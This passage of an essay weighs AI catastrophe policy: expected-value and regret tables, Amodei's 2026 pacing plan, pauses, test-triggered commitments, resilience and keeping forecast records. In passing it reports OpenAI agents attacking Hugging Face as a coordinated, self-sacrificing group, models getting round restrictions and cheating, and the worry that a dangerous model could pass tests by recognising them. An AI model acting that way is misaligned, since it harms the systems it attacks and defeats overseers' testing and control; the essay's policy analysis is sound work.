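The break-even formula applies expected value, the rule of choosing the option with the best average result. Other rules are meant to avoid using the disputed probability. The next table compares three policies at three levels of risk. The cheap measures cost 0.05% of the stakes and remove a tenth of the risk, while the pause costs 2% and removes half. Each figure is the expected loss, including the cost of the policy.

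| Policy | If the risk is 0.1% | If it is 3% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10% | 3.00% | 20.00% |
| Cheap measures | 0.14% | 2.75% | 18.05% |
| Strict pause | 2.05% | 3.50% | 12.00% |

Someone who follows expected value does nothing if their overall estimate of the risk is below 0.5%, takes the cheap measures if it is between 0.5% and about 4.9%, and pauses above that. Critics object that this rule lets tiny chances of enormous losses decide everything. If the stakes include trillions of future people, the losses from almost any measure are negligible by comparison, so the measure is worth taking even at a risk of one in a million. But a pause might also have a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for example by starting a war, so the decision depends on comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

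The precautionary principle has a mild form and a strict one. Governments adopted the mild form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. Few people in the AI dispute should object to that, because someone still has to show that a measure is cost-effective. The strict form forbids an activity until someone shows it is safe, a condition similar to the one in the 2025 statement on superintelligence. In the table, the strict form favours the pause, which has the least bad worst case. Cass Sunstein objects that the strict form forbids every option, since doing nothing and taking precautions both carry risks. For instance, a country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal.

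When people can't agree on the probabilities at all, analysts of deep uncertainty look for a policy that does tolerably well in many scenarios. One method measures regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy in the same scenario. The largest regret is 1.95 points for the pause, when the risk is 0.1%, and 6.05 points for the cheap measures, when the risk is 20%, so the pause is the better choice by this method. But without the 20% column, the largest regret for the cheap measures is only 0.04 points, and they become the better choice by a wide margin. Deciding which scenarios are realistic enough to include therefore means judging their probability, even if nobody gives a number.

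### Waiting for evidence

The first International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments deciding when to act. If they act early, they may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence and AI then improves suddenly, they may be unprepared, or it may be too late for any measure to work.

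In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn against waiting for more evidence. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s delayed regulation partly by asking for more evidence. Both dangers turned out to be real, so these cases don't show how often a demand for evidence is a stalling tactic. A stronger and more general argument is that companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, so a government that waits without requiring them to disclose anything may learn very little.

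In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues put more emphasis on basing policy on evidence, but they also want policy to produce it. They recommend encouraging companies to test models before release, making them disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers. Casper and his co-authors want much the same, and list 15 goals for regulation that would help people find and study risks. The two groups disagree mostly about how much a government should do before that evidence is available.

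### Amodei's plan to slow down

Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, with stricter rules later if AI became more of a threat, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he wanted development itself to slow, for two reasons given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face had acted as a devoted group, with some sacrificing themselves for the others. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a forecast that people can check by September 2027.

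The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to what its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei says this does not mean halting training. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine.

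Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. In the formula, *r* has risen because researchers can learn more during the delay. Suppose two years would remove a third of the risk, and each year's delay in new medicines would lead to 30 million deaths, half the annual total. About 0.73% of the people alive would die because of the delay, but on average it would save more lives than it lost at any risk above 2.2%.

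Someone who expects AI to spread slowly should expect much less harm from delaying it. If clinical trials and hospitals are the bottleneck, then slowing the invention of new models for a year delays few cures. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion is usually an argument against drastic measures, but it also implies that a short slowdown would do less harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he has to accept that a slowdown would do more.

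*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, regulate the pace of frontier development, and set a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Under this limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build better ones. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work and has delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks.

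Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much delay such measures would cause. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day period would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay, which Amodei calls "very substantial", would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Amodei wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment, benefits that estimates of delay don't measure.

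Small delays can matter when the stakes are this large. If a year's delay would remove 10% of the risk and shorter delays would reduce it proportionally, a two-week delay would remove about 0.4% of it. At a 5% risk of extinction, that would save about 1.6 million lives on average. Someone who shares Bostrom's hopes for medicine would weigh this against the people who die during those two weeks.

### The answers from rivals and governments

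Sam Altman had already said in July that companies might have to slow down so that society could "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman called the plan for embedded evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would follow, as Huamani and Chan report. He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law.

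Mark Zuckerberg, who trusts market forces and liability to keep AI safe, rejected a coordinated slowdown. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (Business Times, 2026) describes Meta's delay of several months to its Muse model, which he could cite as evidence that a company will delay a model unprompted. Jensen Huang has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

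Liability works well for ordinary harm, but a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so it has too little reason to spend money on prevention. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the law should keep liability and add regulation.

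Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-policing by the industry. Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and was about to sell shares to the public. A leading company gains from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. This is a good reason for someone outside the industry to write and enforce the rule, though the rule may still be a good one. Embedded evaluators would help only if they could publish their findings, and in October Anthropic was able to redact much of METR's evidence.

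On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories included OpenAI, which supports a slowdown, and Meta, which opposes one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the terms binding.

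China is the hardest part of the plan. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that President Trump refused to slow down because he wants the United States to keep its lead, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the proposals as "fearmongering". The Chinese reaction is unsurprising, since Amodei's essay also called a Chinese lead a grave danger. In the same article, John Strand, who owns a security firm, argues that each side will slow down only if it believes the other will. Carlsmith's example of two countries illustrates the same problem.

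Amodei would start with the easiest agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then move to shared pre-release tests, and only later to a limit on self-improvement. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. That is true as long as the delay is shorter than the American lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China. Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) shows how far the two countries are from a treaty.

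### A pause and how to enforce it

At the DealBook Summit in November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies blocked them for years. The pause would exempt specialised models, such as AlphaFold and voice models. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and would spend the time making them more reliable and helping to repair vital infrastructure. These terms make the pause much less burdensome, because customers would lose only future improvements.

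Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This seems exaggerated at present, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres, which only a few companies can afford and which are hard to hide. But the objection becomes stronger with time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a developer would need only about one-eightieth as much after four years. Inspectors would then have to watch many more computers, including much smaller ones. A two-year pause is therefore much easier to enforce without intrusive surveillance than a 20-year one, which is a reason to say in advance what would end a pause.

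Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Amodei considers stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. A pause would have large drawbacks and add little safety if one or two years are enough, but Amodei's measures would not provide enough time if alignment takes ten.

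### Commitments triggered by test results

People who disagree about the risk can sometimes agree in advance on what to do if a test goes badly. Companies already do this on a small scale. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that in September OpenAI delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards and make sure it met a critical cybersecurity threshold. Sloan (2026) writes in *Pacing consensus* that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies have shared safety standards.

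Such a commitment can appeal to both sides because they disagree about how likely its trigger is. The pause in the earlier table gives up 2% of the stakes and removes half the risk, so it breaks even when the risk is 4%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.5% should reject it now. But the sceptic might see a 3% chance that a specified test result will raise their estimate above 4%. Promising to pause if that happens has an expected loss of 0.03 × 2%, or 0.06% of the stakes, and the sceptic would want to pause in that case anyway. A worried person who sees a 40% chance of the same result gets a commitment to a pause they think they will probably need.

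The agreement works only if the test gives warning early enough and a dangerous model can't pass by recognising that it is being tested. Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough for this, and prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, which inspectors can measure without judging whether a model is safe. A cap is cruder because it also slows harmless work, but a company would find it harder to argue its way around. A threshold also needs a definite consequence. Anthropic said this autumn that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and a few weeks later it announced the 14-day wait. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that response is enough.

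### Resilience

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor propose making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They want governments to reduce uncertainty by funding research on risks and requiring incident reports, and to help defenders use AI as quickly as attackers do. A hospital with tested backups can recover from a cyberattack whether a criminal or a runaway AI agent launched it, so such measures are worthwhile even if the fears of catastrophe are wrong.

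The summer's events support part of the argument for resilience. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face told the DealBook panel how the company had used AI to fight back, and Anthropic reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. But AI has found flaws in other people's software much faster than maintainers have fixed them, so a government that relies on resilience has to pay for fixing flaws as well as finding them.

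Advocates of urgent caution doubt that resilience measures would stop a superintelligence. If these measures cost 0.05% of the stakes and remove a tenth of the risk, they break even when the probability of catastrophe is 0.5%. If they remove only a hundredth of the risk, that probability rises to 5%. The two sides disagree more sharply about restricting powerful AI to a few organizations. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions because they weaken competition and leave society dependent on a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. Their opponents reply that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

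### Measures both sides can support

Supporters of urgent caution and of restraint agree most on measures that are cheap, produce evidence or take effect only after a warning. The joint essay had already reported agreement on disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection.

| Measure | Urgent caution | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside audits | Supports | Supports |
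| Better computer security and faster repairs | Supports, but thinks it insufficient | Supports as a main policy |
| Building the ability to slow AI down later | Supports | Can support if the powers have clear limits |
| Slowing down after a specified test result | Supports if the warning comes early enough | Can support if the result would be surprising |
| A waiting period before new models do AI research | Supports, often for longer than 90 days | Can support if it is short and cheap |
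| Keeping powerful models in few hands | Often supports | Narayanan and Kapoor oppose |
| An immediate pause | Many support | Mostly opposes |

A person who believes in restraint and also expects markets to keep AI safe may reject some of the upper rows, but weak evidence for catastrophe doesn't by itself justify rejecting them. Agreement on the upper rows also doesn't settle the argument about the last one. If the shared measures remove a tenth of the risk, someone who started at 20% is still at 18% and has good reason to keep arguing for a pause, while someone who started at 0.1% has good reason to stop at those measures.

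## Recording a view and revising it

A company can commit in advance to slowing down if a test goes badly, and a person can commit to changing a belief in the same way. This requires a written record, because people who rely on memory tend to think they expected whatever happened. A useful record includes the exact event, a date, an estimate with a range, the main reasons for the estimate, and the observations that would raise or lower it and by how much.

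### Wording the event

A forecast should be worded so that someone who could see the future could judge it without asking what it means. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) calls this the clairvoyance test. "AI will turn out badly" fails the test, but "existential catastrophe" passes under the definition that Rosenberg and colleagues gave their participants. They defined it as either human extinction before 2100 or a collapse that begins before then and keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

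The record also needs predictions about the next few years, which can be scored soon enough to help revise the view. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are hard to score because the wording was vague or nobody can find the figures. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is much more useful because it can be compared with the true figure, which was about 6.1 billion.

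A forecast needs a date because small risks add up. If the risk of an event is *f* each year, the chance of it happening at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war means a 63% risk over a century. Tetlock and colleagues note that people usually underestimate how fast such risks accumulate.

### A worked record

The numbers in this example record are illustrative, not recommended. On December 5, 2026, Ruth writes down her probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. She starts at 2% and applies three likelihood ratios.

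| Evidence | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.0204 | 2.0% |
| AI is improving fast and speeding up AI research | 3 | 0.0612 | 5.8% |
| Models get round restrictions and cheat | 1.5 | 0.0918 | 8.4% |
| AI has not yet caused very large harm | 0.7 | 0.0643 | 6.0% |

The ratio of 0.7 means Ruth thinks a world heading for catastrophe would have had about a 30% chance of a very large disaster by now, while a safe world would have had almost no chance of one. Someone who expects AI to behave well until it can take over would use a ratio close to 1.

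The ratio of 3 is the easiest to get wrong, because it has to apply to catastrophe and not just to fast progress. If Ruth's 2% comes from a 20% chance of early superintelligence and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, evidence with a ratio of 3 for early superintelligence has a ratio of only 2.2 for catastrophe. Her final estimate would then be 4.5%. For the 3 in the table to be right, her evidence about pace would need a ratio of about 5.5 for early superintelligence.

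Ruth then recalculates the result, changing one input at a time to the lowest and highest values she finds plausible.

| Input | Plausible values | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5% to 8% | 1.6% to 22% |
| Ratio for pace | 1 to 5 | 2.1% to 9.7% |
| Ratio for misbehaviour | 1 to 2 | 4.1% to 7.9% |
| Ratio for the absence of very large harm | 0.5 to 1 | 4.4% to 8.4% |

Doubling any of the ratios has the same effect on the final odds as doubling the starting odds. Ruth's starting probability therefore matters most, because it is the input she is least sure of. With the same three ratios, a person who started at 0.12% would end at 0.4%, and one who started at 20% would end at 44%. Ruth would learn more from spending an hour on her choice of reference class than on whether the 1.5 should be 1.7. She records her estimate as 6%, with a range of 1.5% to 20%.

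Finally, she lists two things that could happen by the end of 2028.

| Observation | Chance of a yes | Estimate after a yes | Estimate after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents acting without permission do at least $10 billion of damage in one incident | 15% | 16% | 4.2% |
| METR's time horizon takes more than a year to double | 20% | 3% | 6.8% |

### Checking that the numbers fit together

In each row, the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal the present estimate. For the damage question, 0.15 × 16% + 0.85 × 4.2% is about 6%. People often forget to fill in the last column. If Ruth planned to move to 16% after a disaster but stay at 6% without one, the average would be 7.5%. She would then have to either raise her estimate to 7.5% today or plan to lower it slightly if two years pass without such a disaster.

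Carlsmith explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that he found a mistake of this kind in his own 5% estimate. He had given a 65% chance to advanced, goal-directed AI by 2070, so his 5% implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems arrived. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that, so the 5% was too low. This reasoning assumes that the later fear would be justified. Carlsmith points out that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash today just because they know they will panic on the plane.

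The averages also limit how far anyone can expect to move. At 6%, Ruth would be inconsistent if she thought she was more likely than not to reach 12% one day. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom has to think there is less than a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) illustrates the rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Judges took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof because they believed witches pretended to be virtuous.

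The rule is about the average change in your estimate, so you may still be able to predict its most likely direction. Carlsmith gives an example that he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. A mile downstream, a sign will tell you if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance you will see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance you will see the sign and lower it to zero, so the average stays at 8%. Similarly, someone who thinks superintelligence is likely but probably safe can expect to grow somewhat more worried as it approaches, but can't expect to go from 8% to 50%.

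### Scoring the record

The Brier score measures how close forecasts came to what happened. For a question with two possible answers, you take the difference between the probability the forecaster gave each answer and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), square both differences and add them. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives the example of a forecaster who says 75% and is right. The score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

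Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes 75% and reports it can expect an average of 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125, or 0.375. Reporting either 100% or 50% instead would raise the expected score to 0.5.

Suppose neither of Ruth's two observations has happened by the end of 2028. Her 15% scores 0.045 and her 20% scores 0.08, for an average of about 0.06. A sceptical friend who gave 3% to the damage and 60% to the slowdown gets a worse average of 0.36, almost entirely because the slowdown didn't happen. Two questions are far too few to show who is the better forecaster. Ruth also has to update her main estimate, which falls to about 4.8% if the two answers are independent pieces of evidence. This moves her towards her friend's view of the danger, even though her forecasts scored better.

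### Whether calibration training helps

Practice with feedback improves short-term forecasts a little. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in four years of forecasting tournaments for US intelligence agencies.

Calibration training may make people less confident in general without teaching them to recognise when they are likely to be wrong. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course lasting three to four hours. Before the course, the ranges analysts gave for the populations of cities were too narrow, and training improved them. But on true-or-false questions the analysts were already too cautious, and training made them more so. Stone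 and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that feedback on performance reduced overconfidence but made people no better at telling true statements from false ones.

Skill at calibration also transfers poorly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgements each. Almost all the learning came after the first round of feedback, and the training helped modestly with some related tasks and not at all with two others. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, trained petroleum engineering students on general-knowledge questions. The share of the students' 80% ranges that contained the right answer rose from 42% to 59%. On questions about petroleum engineering, the share was 50%, no better than for untrained students.

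If training on questions like the length of the Nile barely helps engineers with engineering questions, it is unlikely to help much with questions about human extinction. None of these studies tested forecasts of rare events decades away. The 2024 study by Tetlock and colleagues comes closest, with forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small, and the researchers excluded events with a base rate below 5%, so the results are little guide to forecasting a risk of 2%. Ruth should still do the training, since it takes only an hour and will probably improve her forecasts for 2028, but it gives her no reason to narrow the range around her 6%.

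### A date for thinking again

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, published in June 2025, the LessWrong user Valentine asked people worried about AI to pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 came and the situation felt "basically like it does today". Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. Valentine suspected that emotional distress might be driving much of the fear, in which case the danger would always seem to be growing and AGI would always seem to be just around the corner.

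Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that most people he knew with fairly short timelines expected the critical period to be around 2032 to 2037, so a quiet start to 2028 would not count against about 80% of registered forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected AGI sooner than most, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Another commenter objected that a quiet 2028 would be evidence about timing but hardly any about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Others thought the order was backwards, and that people should rest now and work hardest when the danger was close.

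The objections to the date are right. If Ruth's 6% were spread evenly over the years to 2100, two quiet years would lower it only to 5.8%. But Valentine was also right that worried people should say in advance what would make them reconsider. Doing so is the best answer to the charge that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The proposal's main weakness is that it relies on how the situation "feels". AI can already do far more than in June 2025, yet someone could still say in 2028 that the situation feels dire in the same old way. Commenters on the post suggested better signs, such as whether AI companies' revenue keeps growing and whether they start building much larger training systems. One commenter expected growth in computing power to slow by about 2030 and suggested a review in 2032 or 2034.

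A sceptic should set a matching test. "Nobody has died yet" is a poor one, because most worried people also expect 2028 to be quiet. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.5% might write that they will raise their estimate to 2%, and reconsider their opposition to slowing down, if an independent evaluator finds by January 2028 that AI does most of the research at a leading company. To be consistent, they must give that finding at most a 25% chance. Carlsmith applies the same check to sceptics who are waiting for a paper in *Nature*. If they see a 10% chance of such a paper within ten years, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above 0.1%.

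### Mistakes in keeping a record

The most tempting mistake is to change what counts after seeing the result. Suppose AI agents do $12 billion of damage in 2028, and Ruth decides the damage doesn't count because a human criminal set them loose. She may have a good argument, but she should score the forecast as she wrote it, then add a new, dated entry with the revised wording and her reason for the change. She might also claim that a disaster didn't happen because the warning worked. That can be true, as it was for smog, but it is convincing only if she wrote down beforehand what a successful warning would look like. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that opponents negotiate "reputational bets", in which each agrees in advance how much to change their view after a given result, and that public scorecards record who kept their word.

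People also tend to follow their social circle. In the adversarial collaboration, one highly informative question for each group was whether trusted peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect new information than a wish to fit in. Ruth can separate the two by writing down her own estimate before asking her friends for theirs. If five of them then move to 20%, she should ask what they read. If they all read the same essay, she should read it and count it once. If nobody can name anything new, she has little reason to change her estimate.

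The last mistake is to give a more precise estimate than the inputs justify. Ruth's calculation gives 6.04%, but her starting probability could be off by a factor of four, so the decimals mean nothing. Replacing the number with vague words is just as bad. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as good odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They analysed 888,328 forecasts of world events and found that rounding them into seven categories, like those US intelligence agencies use, consistently made them less accurate. Those forecasts covered much shorter periods than Ruth's, but coarse categories would do even more harm in a dispute over small probabilities. With seven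 equal categories, 1% and 14% would count as the same estimate, even though 1% favoured cheap measures and 14% favoured a strict pause in the earlier comparison of policies.
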